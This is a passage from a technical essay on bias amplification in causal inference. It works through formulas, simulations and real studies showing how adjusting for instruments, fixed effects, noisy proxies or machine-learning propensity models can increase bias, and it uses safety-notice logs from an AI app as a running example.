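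Biases can also cancel completely. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) constructs a population with a binary treatment that has no effect and two binary covariates that account for all of the confounding. Comparing treated and untreated cases without adjustment gives an estimate of exactly zero, which is correct. Adjusting for either covariate alone gives a positive estimate. An analyst who had recorded only one covariate would get a more accurate estimate by not adjusting for it, but could not learn this from the data.

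Gelman had these cancelling errors in mind, and his reluctance to make a principle of them seems right. Nobody should leave out W in the hope that its bias cancels another of unknown size. Sometimes, though, an analyst knows enough about the system to argue about the signs of the biases. If everything that raises the number of notices also plausibly raises later harm, the analyst can set unmasking aside and consider only amplification. Steiner and Kim mention such partial knowledge as one of the few things that can justify believing that adjustment has brought the estimate closer to the truth.

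### Groups whose effects are unrelated

Analysts often adjust for group membership by giving each group its own indicator variable, known as a fixed effect. In a usage log, the groups might be countries or the businesses that build products on the model. Many practitioners think this adjustment can do no harm, because it removes every difference between groups, recorded or not.

Middleton and colleagues show that fixed effects can amplify bias without removing any, even when the groups differ in both treatment and outcome. The bias from omitting the group indicators is the covariance, across groups, between each group's effect on the treatment and its effect on the outcome. Suppose local rules make notices frequent in some countries, and differences in who uses the app make harm frequent in some countries, but the two patterns are uncorrelated. Country then affects both variables, as a confounder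 would, even though the covariance is zero. Adjusting for country removes no bias, and it removes all the variation in notices between countries.

Checking whether the estimated covariance is close to zero is not a reliable way to decide whether to drop the country indicators, because the regression misestimates the countries' effects on harm by an amount proportional to the bias in the treatment effect. If country explained 64 percent of the variance in notices and distress behaved as in the running example, the estimated covariance would converge to −0.64 × 0.333 = −0.213 even if the true value were zero. The countries with the most notices would look the safest, for the same reason that Z had a negative coefficient.

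### Covariates measured with error

Few logged columns measure exactly what they stand for. Suppose the app bases its notices on a moderation score computed from all of a user's conversations, but the log keeps only a score computed from a small sample of them. The reliability of the logged score, γ, is the share of its variance that comes from the full score. Steiner and Kim obtain

adjusted bias = [c₁c₂ + c₃c₄(1 − γ)]/(1 − c₃²γ).

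Because of the noise, adjustment removes only a share γ of the covariate's own bias. It also removes less of the variation in treatment, so it amplifies the remaining bias less. With c₄ = 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, the bias after adjustment is (0.12 + 0.04)/0.68 = 0.235, compared with 0.333 for a perfect score and 0.20 with no adjustment. With c₄ = 0.4 it is 0.412, compared with 0.333 for a perfect score and 0.44 with no adjustment. In both cases the noise moves the result towards the unadjusted bias. The break-even value of c₄ stays at 0.267, so as long as the biases share a sign, a bad measurement cannot turn a harmful adjustment into a helpful one.

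When biases offset each other, adjusting for a noisy covariate can leave less bias than adjusting for an accurate one. Suppose c₄ is −0.4, perhaps because moderation in the previous month had put high-scoring users off. The unadjusted bias is 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.20. Adjusting for a perfect score changes it to +0.333, but adjusting for a score with a reliability of 0.5 leaves only −0.06, and at a reliability of 0.625 the bias disappears. This cancellation is a coincidence of the numbers, and no analyst could aim for it, but the example shows that improving a classifier doesn't necessarily improve the estimates that rely on its scores.

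Noise also makes a routine check less reliable. After matching or regression, analysts usually confirm that treated and untreated cases have similar covariate values. In the example with a reliability of 0.5, adjustment would balance the logged score perfectly. But two users one standard deviation apart in notices would still differ by 0.59 standard deviations in the full score, down from 0.80, and their expected difference in distress would have risen from 0.30 to 0.44. Steiner and Kim note that with several covariates in the regression, the imbalance in the true score can end up larger than it was before adjustment.

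All of this assumes that the noise doesn't affect the treatment. If the app uses the noisy score to decide who sees a notice, the score's errors affect the treatment, and the formula no longer applies.

### Covariates that stand in for the hidden confounder

Epidemiologists have long held that adjusting for a badly measured confounder is better than not adjusting. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) traces this view to a 1980 paper by Sander Greenland and lists later work that found conditions under which it holds, as well as counterexamples. In the linear model, adjusting reduces bias if the badly measured variable is the only confounder. When c₁c₂ is zero in Steiner and Kim's formula, the remaining bias is the covariate's own bias times (1 − γ)/(1 − c₃²γ), a multiplier that is always below 1.

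The same reasoning applies to a proxy for distress. Suppose the log held a sentiment score for each user's messages that measured distress with a reliability of 0.5 and played no other part in the system. Distress, with its effect of 0.3 on notices, then replaces the covariate in the formula. Adjusting for the score reduces the bias from 0.12 to 0.12 × 0.5/(1 − 0.09 × 0.5) = 0.063, so the score, unlike app version, is worth adjusting for.

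How much the proxy helps depends on how strongly distress drives the notices. If the effect were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the bias would start at 0.36 and the same proxy would reduce it only to 0.303. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* examines this problem in American health surveys, using a poverty index as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which nobody can measure directly, when estimating the effect of smoking on lung cancer. In the early 1970s the index had almost no relation to who smoked. By 2015–16 poorer people were clearly more likely to smoke, so whatever the index misses about socioeconomic status would now bias an estimate of smoking's effect more. Part of the apparent increase may come from a change in units, since the standard errors on the index also grew by a factor of two hundred or more. But even if the earlier survey recorded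 the index in hundredths, the confidence intervals for the two periods would not overlap.

A real moderation score probably does both jobs. It leads directly to notices, and because distressed users write the kind of messages that raise it, it also carries information about distress. With a correlation of ρ between M and U, the unadjusted bias becomes

c₁c₂ + c₃c₄ + ρ(c₂c₃ + c₁c₄),

and Steiner and Kim show that adjusting for M changes it to

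c₁c₂(1 − ρ²)/(1 − (c₃ + c₁ρ)²).

The correlation between M and distress shrinks the numerator, because holding M equal also holds part of distress equal. But it can also shrink the denominator, which increases the bias, because M now predicts the notices both through its own effect and through its association with distress. With c₄ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the bias before adjustment is 0.375. Adjustment removes everything that runs through M and a quarter of the bias from distress, which leaves 0.09. But M now explains 90 percent of the variance in notices instead of 64 percent, so the 0.09 grows by a factor of 10.3, to 0.92. Adjusting for a covariate that has a correlation of 0.5 with the hidden confounder therefore makes the estimate far worse than adjusting for an uncorrelated covariate did.

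That comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the correlation, because it holds M's direct effect on notices at 0.8 and lets R² rise. An analyst observes R², not the direct effect. If M explained 64 percent of the variance in notices, with a direct effect of 0.65 and the rest from its association with distress, adjustment would lower the bias from 0.33 to 0.25. At a given R², then, a covariate that tracks the hidden confounder is better than one that does not. This is a reason to prefer covariates that are informative about the user's state of mind over ones that only describe the system's setup, but it doesn't guarantee that adjusting for them will reduce the bias. Steiner and Kim find that, for a covariate with a direct effect of 0.9 on treatment, some combinations of coefficients make adjustment increase the bias even when the covariate is almost perfectly correlated with the hidden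 confounder.

The clearest demonstration comes from a simulation by Stokes and colleagues. They generated 5,000 datasets of 5,000 cases each, with a true effect of 0.7 and a hidden confounder that raised the treatment and lowered the outcome. Ten recorded covariates affected both the treatment and the hidden confounder, and together they explained 90 percent of the hidden confounder's variance. Without adjustment, the absolute bias was 0.43. Adjusting for all ten covariates increased it to 0.73, slightly more than the true effect, so nearly 65 percent of the adjusted estimates had the wrong sign. In 4,990 of the 5,000 datasets, the adjusted estimate was farther from the truth than the unadjusted one.

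The arithmetic is the same as for the moderation score. The hidden confounder's effects were 0.59 on the treatment and −0.5 on the outcome, a product of 0.295 in absolute value. The covariates reduced that product by nine tenths, to about 0.03, but they also explained 96 percent of the variance in treatment, which gives an amplification factor of 25. About 87 percent of the remaining variance in treatment came from the unexplained part of the hidden confounder, so the adjusted regression estimated the effect mostly from confounded variation.

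The design is extreme because pure chance contributes only half a percent of the treatment's variance, and few real treatments are that predictable. Adjustment would have reduced the hidden bias from its initial 0.43 if the factor multiplying the remaining 0.03 had been below about 14.6, which corresponds to an R² of 93 percent. The simulation therefore shows that capturing most of a hidden confounder is not enough when the covariates leave almost no other variation in the treatment, but it does not show how often that happens.

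Stokes and colleagues also argue that some simulations with more reassuring results understated the problem. A researcher might simulate stronger hidden confounding by raising the confounder's effect on the treatment and leaving the other coefficients unchanged. In the paper's example, raising that effect from 0.3 to 0.55 increases the treatment's variance from 1 to 1.21, so the covariate's share of the variance falls from 36 to 30 percent. This weakens the covariate's amplifying effect while strengthening the confounder. When Stokes and colleagues held the treatment's variance fixed by reducing its random component, the same increase in confounding produced a larger bias after adjustment.

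## Binary treatments, non-linear models and machine-learning adjustment

So far the treatment has been a share of conversations, and nearly every relation has been linear. But most safety interventions are either on or off, such as showing a user the notice or routing a request to the cautious model. Analysts with a large log also tend to adjust with flexible machine-learning models instead of linear regression. Amplification can still occur in both cases, but it is no longer certain with a binary treatment, and it is easier to overlook with machine learning.

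### Conditions for amplification with a binary treatment

Let A be 1 for users who saw a notice and 0 for the rest, with Z an instrument and U a hidden confounder as before. The adjusted estimate now compares the two groups at each value of Z and averages the differences over all users. Ding and colleagues proved that

adjusted estimate ≥ unadjusted estimate ≥ true effect

if two conditions hold, for both a = 0 and a = 1:

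(a) P(A = 1 | Z = z) never falls as z rises, and neither P(A = 1 | U = u) nor E(Y | A = a, U = u) falls as u rises;

(b) E(Y | A = a, Z = z) never rises as z rises.

Condition (a) makes the arrows Z → A, U → A and U → Y positive on average. The analyst can code Z and U in whichever direction achieves this. If the confounder raises the treatment but lowers the outcome, applying the theorem to −Y shows that both estimates fall below the truth instead of above it. Condition (b) involves only logged variables, so the analyst can check it.

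Condition (b) can hold even when Z affects the outcome only through the treatment, for the same reason that app version has a coefficient of −0.267 in the linear example. Among users who saw a notice, and among those who did not, users on recent versions tend to be more distressed, so Y falls as Z rises.

This reasoning can fail if Z and U interact in producing the treatment. Ding and colleagues therefore give two models in which it holds:

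P(A = 1 | Z = z, U = u) = β(z) + γ(u), or P(A = 1 | Z = z, U = u) = β(z)γ(u).

In the additive model, moving to an older version adds the same number of percentage points to everyone's chance of a notice. In the multiplicative model, it multiplies everyone's chance by the same factor. Under either model, the signs of the arrows imply condition (b), provided the largest values U can take meet a technical requirement.

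A staged release can fit the multiplicative model exactly. Suppose the company switches the feature on for a random 90 percent of accounts on one version and a random 20 percent on another, and a filter fires more often for distressed users. A user's chance of getting a notice is the chance that the feature is on times the chance that the filter fires. If distress also raises the outcome, adjusting for version cannot reduce the bias and will normally increase it.

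When there are several covariates, the propensity score replaces Z. The ordering holds if users with higher potential outcomes are more likely to receive the treatment, and if the average outcome in each treatment group has zero or negative covariance with the propensity score. This version of the theorem does not assume a causal diagram, so it also applies to covariates that affect the outcome directly.

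### Two cases worked by hand

Ding and colleagues give small numerical examples in which all four variables are binary and Z and U are independent, each equal to 1 for half the population. As an illustration, suppose a notice in an app encourages users to open a helpline page. Z = 1 means a long-established app version, U = 1 means a distressed user, and Y = 1 means the user opens the page.

| | Case 1 | Case 3 |
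|---|---|---|
| Chance of a notice, established version: distressed, not distressed | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Chance of a notice, recent version: distressed, not distressed | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1 |
| Chance of opening the page after a notice: distressed, not distressed | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Chance of opening the page without a notice: distressed, not distressed | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.01 |
| True effect | 0.0550 | 0.0150 |
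| Unadjusted estimate | 0.0574 | 0.0173 |
| Adjusted estimate | 0.0584 | 0.0172 |

In Case 1, a notice raises the chance of opening the page by 0.06 for distressed users and 0.05 for the others, which averages to 0.0550. Half of the distressed users and 35 percent of the others see a notice, so distressed users make up 0.50/0.85 = 58.8 percent of those who saw a notice and 0.50/1.15 = 43.5 percent of those who did not. Users who saw a notice open the page with probability 0.06 + 0.02 × 0.588 = 0.07176, and users who saw no notice open it with probability 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.435 = 0.01435, a difference of 0.0574.

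On the established version, 57.1 percent of users with a notice and 33.3 percent of those without are distressed, and the difference in outcomes is 0.0581. On the recent version, the shares are 66.7 and 47.1 percent, and the difference is 0.0586. Averaging the two differences to adjust for version gives 0.0584, so the bias grows from 0.0024 to 0.0034, or by 39 percent. The linear formula gives a similar amplification factor of 1.45, since version explains 31 percent of the variance in notices.

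In an unbiased comparison, half of each group would be distressed, as in the population. Averaging over the two versions moves both groups further from 50 percent, raising the distressed share from 58.8 to 61.9 percent among users with a notice and lowering it from 43.5 to 40.2 percent among those without.

In Case 3, distress or the established version alone raises the chance of a notice from 10 to 40 percent, but both together raise it only to 50 percent. Because of this interaction, distress among users who saw no notice is more common on the established version (45.5 percent) than on the recent one (40 percent). Adjustment gives the established version more weight, which raises the distressed share in this group from 42.3 to 42.7 percent, slightly closer to 50. Among users with a notice, distress does not affect the outcome, so the share who are distressed does not matter. The bias therefore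 falls by about 5 percent.

Ding and colleagues also generated a million such models by drawing all ten probabilities (for Z, U, the treatment and the outcome) uniformly between 0 and 1. Adjusting for the instrument increased the bias in 68 percent of them. That figure does not estimate how often adjustment increases bias in practice, because uniform draws weight implausible systems as heavily as plausible ones. For example, in half of the draws, distress makes a notice more likely on one version and less likely on the other. The percentage also counts a negligible increase in bias the same as a large one, and Z is a perfect instrument in every draw.

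### Pearl's non-linear exceptions

Pearl had earlier found exceptions of another kind, with a continuous treatment. Keep the linear equation for the notices, but let the effect of distress on harm depend on how many notices the user sees:

Y = f(A) + U g(A) + e₂.

At treatment level a, the unadjusted bias in the slope is B₀ = c₁[a g′(a) + g(a)]. Among users with Z = z, it is

B_z = [B₀ − c₁c₃ g′(a) z]/(1 − c₃²).

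If g is constant, this is the linear result. Suppose instead that g(a) = 0.4 + 0.2a, so distress matters more among users who see many notices. At an average level of notices (a = 0), the unadjusted bias is 0.12, as before. Adjusting for Z raises it to 0.333 among users whose version has an average Z, but lowers it to 0.067 among those whose version's Z is two standard deviations above average. In Pearl's other example, g(a) = k/a for some constant k. The unadjusted bias is then zero, but B_z is zero only at z = 0, so adjusting for Z creates bias at every other value of z.

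These exceptions hold only at particular values of z. Because Z has mean zero, averaging B_z over all versions cancels the extra term and leaves B₀/(1 − c₃²), which is 0.333 in the first example and zero in the second. Pearl's exceptions therefore matter mainly to an analyst who wants the effect for one version, whereas the small improvement in Case 3 remains after averaging.

A covariate can also have a non-linear effect on the outcome. Stokes and colleagues point out that if harm depends on both a covariate and its square, a linear adjustment leaves some of the bias from that covariate in place. The adjustment still amplifies the bias from the hidden confounder, by a factor the analyst can calculate from the log. Flexible models can remove the covariate's remaining bias.

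### Double machine learning

Double machine learning, also called debiased machine learning, is the standard way to adjust with flexible models. Frauen and colleagues propose it for estimating effects from language-model logs. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method lets analysts adjust for text and images.

An analyst could simply train a model to predict the outcome and compare its predictions with and without the treatment. Kwon and Steiner (2026), in *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference*, explain why this works badly. Flexible methods deliberately simplify the model to avoid fitting noise, and the resulting prediction errors pass straight into the estimated effect. They still fit some noise, which can bias the estimate if the analyst uses the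 same data twice. Double machine learning deals with both problems. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Divide the users at random into, say, five groups.
2. For each group, train one model to predict A from the covariates X and another to predict Y from X, using only the other four groups.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values of A and Y in the group left out.
4. Pool the groups and regress what remains of Y on what remains of A.

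For a binary treatment whose effect varies between users, analysts usually average the following quantity over users instead:

g(1, X) − g(0, X) + A[Y − g(1, X)]/m(X) − (1 − A)[Y − g(0, X)]/(1 − m(X)).

Here g is the predicted outcome and m is the predicted propensity score. The first two terms are the naive estimate, and the others use m to correct it. The two models' errors affect the corrected estimate only through their product. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), each is about 0.03 with a million users, and their product is about 0.001.

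None of this removes hidden confounding. In the running example, the best possible prediction of A from Z is 0.8Z. Subtracting it from A leaves 0.3U + e₁, which has a variance of 0.36, and the regression in step 4 converges to +0.233, the same value as ordinary regression. Frauen and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context capture all the confounding in routing logs.

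The formula for binary treatments is doubly robust, meaning that it gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. Kwon and Steiner describe a case in which amplification still leaves the estimate biased, even though the log records every confounder. In their example, the propensity model correctly includes all the confounders, while the outcome model leaves some out and includes instruments that the propensity model omits. Conditioning on the instruments amplifies the outcome model's bias, and the propensity weights cannot correct this because they balance only the covariates in the propensity model.

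### Better treatment prediction widens the possible bias

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived a formula for the bias that hidden confounders leave after flexible adjustment. In absolute value it is

bias = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S.

The scale S is the residual standard deviation of the outcome divided by that of the treatment, where "residual" means what the recorded variables leave unexplained. C_Y² is the share of the outcome's residual variance that the hidden confounders explain. If they explain a share r of the treatment's residual variance, C_D² is r/(1 − r). ρ is the correlation between the errors that omitting the confounders causes in the two models, so its absolute value can't exceed 1. An analyst can estimate S from the log but has to assume upper limits for the other three to bound the bias.

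Covariates that predict the outcome make S smaller, while those that predict the treatment make it larger because they leave less residual treatment variation to estimate from. The running example, in which ρ is 1, shows how the parts combine.

| | No adjustment | Adjusting for Z |
|---|---|---|
| Residual variance of notices | 1 | 0.36 |
| S | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Distress's share of that residual variance | 9% | 25% |
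| C_D | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| C_Y | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Bias | 0.12 | 0.333 |

The scale S grows by a factor of 1.64 while the bias grows by a factor of 2.78, so S accounts for only about half of the amplification. Most of the rest comes from C_D, which rises because distress explains a larger share of the residual variance. An analyst who assumes that hidden confounders explain at most 10 percent of the residual variance in notices would be right before adjusting for Z but wrong afterwards. The assumed limit has to rise as the treatment model improves, unless the new covariates also capture part of the hidden confounder.

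Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the bound to the effect of eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, on household savings. Eligible people had $19,559 more in net financial assets, and adjusting for income, age and other covariates reduced the difference to about $9,000. The main worry was unrecorded features of employers, such as how much they add to workers' contributions. Chernozhukov and colleagues assumed that these explained 4 percent of the residual variance in assets and about 3 percent in eligibility. The bias could then be as large as $4,196, so the effect would still be positive.

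The covariates in that study explained only 11.4 percent of the variance in eligibility. If they had explained 64 percent, as app version does for notices, the same employer features would have made up about 7 percent of the residual variance in eligibility instead of 3 percent. With everything else unchanged, the possible bias would have been about $10,500, more than the estimated effect.

For the average effect of a binary treatment, S² is the residual variance of the outcome multiplied by the average of 1/[m(X)(1 − m(X))]. This average is 4 if every user has an even chance of treatment. If a better model sorts users into those with a 1 percent chance and those with a 99 percent chance, the average is 101, and S is five times as large. A few extreme scores are enough to raise the average, which is 14 if 1 percent of users have a one-in-a-thousand chance of treatment and everyone else has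 an even chance.

### Text embeddings and lost overlap

Adjusting for text can easily produce such extreme scores. Analysts usually convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its content. If a filter used the same prompt to decide whether the notice appeared, a flexible model can largely reconstruct that decision from the embedding.

*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) derives an upper bound on the overlap that remains. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in predicting the treatment from the representation. The share of texts with a propensity score between α and 1 − α is at most R/α, because each such text adds at least α to the expected errors. If a classifier predicts notices with 1 percent error on new data, at most 10 percent of conversations have a score between 0.1 and 0.9.

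The residual variance of the treatment is also at most the error rate, since m(1 − m) is never larger than the smaller of m and 1 − m. If half of all conversations carry a notice, the variance of the treatment is 0.25. With a 1 percent error rate, the residual variance is at most 0.01, so R² is at least 0.96 and the linear amplification factor is at least 25. A hidden confounder unrelated to the text could then explain at most 4 percent of the variance in notices. This limits the bias before adjustment, but adjustment still multiplies that bias by the amplification factor.

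Neubrander and colleagues study treatments that are part of the text, such as positive wording in a product review. Their remedy is to remove the words that define the treatment before training the representation. Doing the same for safety notices would be risky, because the words that trigger a notice may also be the best recorded evidence of distress.

Estimated propensity scores can be extreme even when the true ones are not. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated a treatment that depended on a single hidden variable and had good overlap by design. They gave the propensity model many sparse, word-like proxies for that variable. As they added more proxies, more of the estimated scores fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. The effect is still recoverable in principle in this setting, but the estimate becomes unstable.

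Predicting treatment accurately can be useful. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) finds that machine learning makes extreme propensity scores more common, but that propensity models with smaller errors are associated with less bias in the estimated effect. Double machine learning assumes that the recorded covariates capture all the confounding, and under that assumption a more accurate propensity model is an improvement.

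### Repeated treatments

When users can see notices every month, a notice in March may change how someone behaves in April, and that behaviour affects whether they see a notice in April. April's behaviour is therefore a confounder for the second notice and a consequence of the first, so adjusting for it in the usual way would block part of the first notice's effect. Epidemiologists often use g-computation instead. They fit one model for the intermediate behaviour and another for the final outcome, then use both to predict what would happen if everyone followed a given sequence of treatments.

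Inoue, Goto and colleagues (2022), in *Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments*, tested whether instruments also amplify bias in g-computation. They simulated two rounds of a binary treatment with a hidden confounder, using 10,000 datasets at each of three sample sizes. The true effect was an increase in the outcome of 8.4 percentage points for treatment in the first round alone and 8.0 for treatment in the second round alone. Without the instrument, g-computation overstated these effects by 5.5 and 4.3 points. Including an instrument generally increased the bias, especially for the round whose treatment it predicted most strongly. The pattern was less clear in samples of 500.

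Inoue and colleagues then made the instrument slightly associated with the hidden confounder. Adjusting for the instrument still increased the bias when the confounder shifted the instrument's mean by 0.01 or 0.05 standard deviations, but reduced it when the shift was 0.1 or more. They therefore recommend including near-instruments unless their link to the hidden confounders is very weak. They describe the threshold as a correlation of 0.1, but if half the population has the confounder, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is a correlation of only about 0.05.

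That threshold does not hold in general. In the running example, if app version had a correlation of 0.05 with distress, adjusting for version would still raise the bias from 0.136 to 0.356.

The simulation grew out of a study of 250,944 American physicians that tested whether payments from opioid manufacturers in 2016 and 2017 raised opioid prescribing in 2018. Payments for other drugs were a possible near-instrument because they strongly predict opioid payments. Without them in the model, physicians paid only in 2016 had an opioid prescribing rate 11.3 points higher than physicians never paid. Adding them reduced the difference to 7.2 points. For physicians paid only in 2017, the difference fell from 7.4 points to 3.6.

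Inoue and colleagues prefer the smaller estimates because of their simulation, but the direction of the change is a better reason. If hidden confounding still makes payments look more influential than they are, the true effects are below even the smaller estimates, so adding the covariate must have reduced the bias. An analyst who suspected that hidden confounding made payments look less influential could not draw that conclusion.

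## Tests where the true effect was known

The formulas give the bias for any set of coefficients, but not which coefficients occur in practice. Researchers have studied this using simulations and real data where they knew the true effect or had an independent estimate of it.

### The dispute over simulations

Myers, Rassen and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of adjusting for instrumental variables on bias and precision*, ran two simulation studies of a common problem in epidemiology, in which an investigator doesn't know whether a covariate that predicts a yes-or-no treatment is an instrument, a near-instrument or a confounder. Adjusting for an instrument or a near-instrument could increase both the bias and the variance of the estimate, but in most scenarios the increase was small compared with the total error. They concluded that investigators should give priority to reducing unmeasured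 confounding, "even at the risk of conditioning on IVs" (instrumental variables).

Ding and colleagues describe the models behind some of these simulations. The instrument, the hidden confounder, the treatment and the outcome are all binary, and the instrument equals 1 for half the population. One set of models is additive, the other is multiplicative, and all effects are positive, so adjusting for the instrument was bound to increase the bias and only the size of the increase was uncertain.

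In the additive model, an instrument that raises everyone's chance of treatment by d explains a share d²/[4p(1 − p)] of the variance in treatment, where p is the proportion of people treated. If half the population is treated and the instrument raises each person's chance by 20 percentage points, that share is 4 percent and the amplification factor is 1.04. To match the factor of 2.78 in the running example, the instrument would have to raise the chance by 80 points. The share can be even smaller when treatment is rare. An instrument that raises the chance from 2 to 8 percent quadruples it but explains only about 2 percent of the variance.

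Pearl's formula therefore predicts small amplification for a yes-or-no treatment with a moderately strong predictor, and the simulations don't contradict it. This is somewhat reassuring for an analyst of rare safety notices, but it doesn't apply to covariates that nearly determine the treatment. For example, the score that a filter uses to trigger a notice can explain most of the variance in notices, even when notices are rare.

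Pearl replied that analysts adjust for many covariates at once, so amplification can build up faster than adjustment removes bias. Suppose sixteen unrelated covariates each explain 4 percent of the variance in notices. As a share of the hidden confounder's original bias, the increase is 4 percent when analysts adjust for the first covariate and 28 percent when they add the sixteenth to the other fifteen.

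This argument has a limit, because adjustment also amplifies the bias from covariates still left out, so later covariates have more bias to remove. If all sixteen covariates are identical and their bias has the same sign as the hidden confounder's, either adjusting for every one reduces the total bias or adjusting for every one increases it. The build-up is dangerous mainly when an analyst has already adjusted for the important confounders and keeps adding columns that predict the treatment but cause little confounding themselves.

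The epidemiologists replied that they meant electronic databases with hundreds or thousands of variables, many of which may be proxies for real confounders even if nobody knows exactly how. A usage log fits that description fairly well. Their case for adjustment is strongest for columns that describe users and weakest for columns that record how the company configured its system.

Stokes, Shrier and Steele (2023), in *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem*, call the 2011 work the only large simulation study of the question. They say its results conflict with theory, because it suggested that amplification hardly arises except with true instruments, while theory allows severe amplification even from confounders. They attribute the conflict to simulations that don't hold the treatment's variance fixed, so that strengthening the hidden confounder also weakens the amplifier.

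In the example from the earlier paper by Stokes and colleagues, the hidden confounder's effect on treatment rises from 0.3 to 0.55. Adjusting for a near-instrument at first added 0.07 to the bias. This rose to 0.09 when they let the variance grow and to 0.14 when they held it fixed. (The coefficients they list imply 0.08, 0.08 and 0.12, which is the same pattern.) Letting the variance grow can distort the results more when treatment is binary, because strengthening a covariate can then reduce the share of treatment it explains, so that stronger amplifiers appear to add less bias.

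None of this makes the 2011 results wrong. As the 2023 paper acknowledges, a simulation that lets the variance change is valid, but it answers a different question from the one readers usually have. Its results also hold only for the parameter values the researchers chose, so a finding about "most scenarios" depends on which scenarios they included. An analyst with an unusually predictable treatment may be in a scenario where the finding doesn't hold.

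### A simulation built on a feeding trial

To get more realistic variances, Stokes and colleagues started from a randomised trial with 294 participants. Parents in the treatment group had access to monthly videos about feeding infants, and the outcome was a questionnaire score for the child's emotional overeating. They took the trial's covariate-adjusted estimate, 0.137, as the true effect. They left the treatment data unchanged, but added an invented hidden confounder and altered three covariates and the outcome so that the treatment no longer looked random.

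Over 10,000 resampled datasets, the unadjusted estimate averaged 0.234, a bias of 0.097. Adjusting for the three covariates increased the bias to 0.225. The standard error in the original trial was 0.053, so adjustment increased the bias from about two standard errors to more than four.

Amplification accounts for only part of the increase. If half the parents received the videos and the covariates are unrelated to each other, the reported covariances imply that the hidden confounder contributed a bias of 0.15 and the three covariates contributed −0.054. Adjusting for the covariates removed their negative bias, which unmasked the full 0.15 and added roughly 0.05 to the total. The covariates also explained about 35 percent of the variance in treatment, which gives an amplification factor of 1.54. Amplification raised the 0.15 to about 0.23, adding roughly 0.08.

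The trial supplied realistic treatment and outcome data, but the confounding was still invented, as in the simulation with ten covariates. The hidden confounder was also strong, since its correlation of 0.5 with the treatment means it explained a quarter of the treatment's variance. The example shows that a moderate R² can be enough for adjustment to make an estimate much worse when the biases also offset each other, but it doesn't show how often real studies meet these conditions.

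### Phone calls that could not have changed past votes

Middleton and colleagues were able to know the true effect without inventing the confounding by using data on 463,489 people from a 2006 American experiment that tested whether prerecorded phone messages increased voter turnout. The experimenters had randomised 1,597 precincts as whole units and had randomised households within each of another 5,838.

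Many people assigned to receive a phone message never got it. Those who did were less likely to have died or moved away, and may have been more willing both to answer the phone and to vote. Comparing people who got the message with everyone who did not, regardless of assignment, therefore turns the experiment into a confounded observational study.

Middleton and colleagues estimated the effect of phone calls on turnout in elections held before the calls. A call in 2006 cannot affect whether someone voted in 2004, so the true effect is zero and any estimated effect is bias. The table gives that bias as a difference in the probability of voting.

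| Election | Adjusting for past voting? | No further adjustment | Adding random assignment | Adding precinct indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 2004 | no | 0.138 | 0.478 | 0.272 |
| General 2002 | no | 0.135 | 0.451 | 0.257 |
| General 2000 | no | 0.131 | 0.451 | 0.257 |
| Primary 2004 | no | 0.094 | 0.285 | 0.172 |
| Primary 2002 | no | 0.093 | 0.288 | 0.174 |
| Primary 2000 | no | 0.113 | 0.370 | 0.217 |
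| General 2004 | yes | 0.017 | 0.077 | 0.037 |
| Primary 2004 | yes | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.037 |

Without adjustment, the phone call appeared to have raised turnout two years before the call by 13.8 percentage points. Adjusting for random assignment, an instrument the experimenters had created, increased this estimate to 47.8 points. The true effect was zero because the call came after the vote, and the standard errors were about 0.4 points, so sampling error can't explain either estimate.

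The jump comes from a change in the comparison group. In the unadjusted analysis, the people who got no message include the control group, many of whom would have answered if called. Adjusting for assignment removes the control group from the comparison. The analysis then compares people who got a message only with people who were assigned one but did not get it, including those who had died or moved.

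The linear formula predicts the result closely, even though the treatment and the outcome are both binary. Middleton and colleagues' breakdown of the bias implies that assignment explained about 71 percent of the variance in contact, which gives an amplification factor of 3.4. Multiplying 0.138 by 3.4 gives 0.47, and the actual bias was 0.478. The prediction is less accurate for the primaries. In 2004 it is 0.32, compared with an actual bias of 0.285.

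### Precinct indicators and past voting

Adding a separate indicator for each precinct roughly doubled the bias. Leaving the indicators out had caused a bias of only 0.001 in the 2004 general election, so adding them removed almost no bias and amplified the bias that remained. Many researchers would add them because turnout surely differs between precincts.

Middleton and colleagues present this as evidence that group indicators can amplify bias without being instruments. Their case is a little less general than it sounds, because in the 1,597 precincts randomised as a whole, a person's precinct determines their assignment, so the indicators partly duplicate the instrument. The same could easily happen in a usage log if a company releases a feature to one country or business customer at a time. An analyst who adds country indicators to remove cultural differences would then also be adjusting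 for the release schedule.

Past voting was a far better covariate. For the 2004 general election, Middleton and colleagues adjusted for turnout in the general elections of 2000 and 2002 and the primaries of 2000, 2002 and 2004. This reduced the bias from 0.138 to 0.017. Adding random assignment to the adjustment raised the bias to 0.077.

Adjusting for everything therefore gave a less biased estimate than adjusting for nothing, and adjusting for past voting without the instrument gave the least biased estimate of the three. The ranking was the same for the 2004 primary. These results support the main point on each side of the simulation dispute. Removing confounding mattered more than avoiding amplification, but avoiding amplification still cut the remaining bias by more than three quarters in the general election.

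The threshold for sets of covariates explains why adjusting for everything did better than adjusting for nothing. In the version from the 2023 paper by Stokes and colleagues, adjustment makes the estimate worse if the amplification factor times the hidden confounder's share of the unadjusted bias is above 1. With past voting in the regression, adding assignment multiplied the hidden bias by about 3.7, but that hidden bias was only about 15 percent of the original total. The product is 0.56, so adjusting for everything left 56 percent of the original bias. If past voting had accounted for less than about 73 percent of the original bias, adjusting for everything would have been worse than adjusting for nothing.

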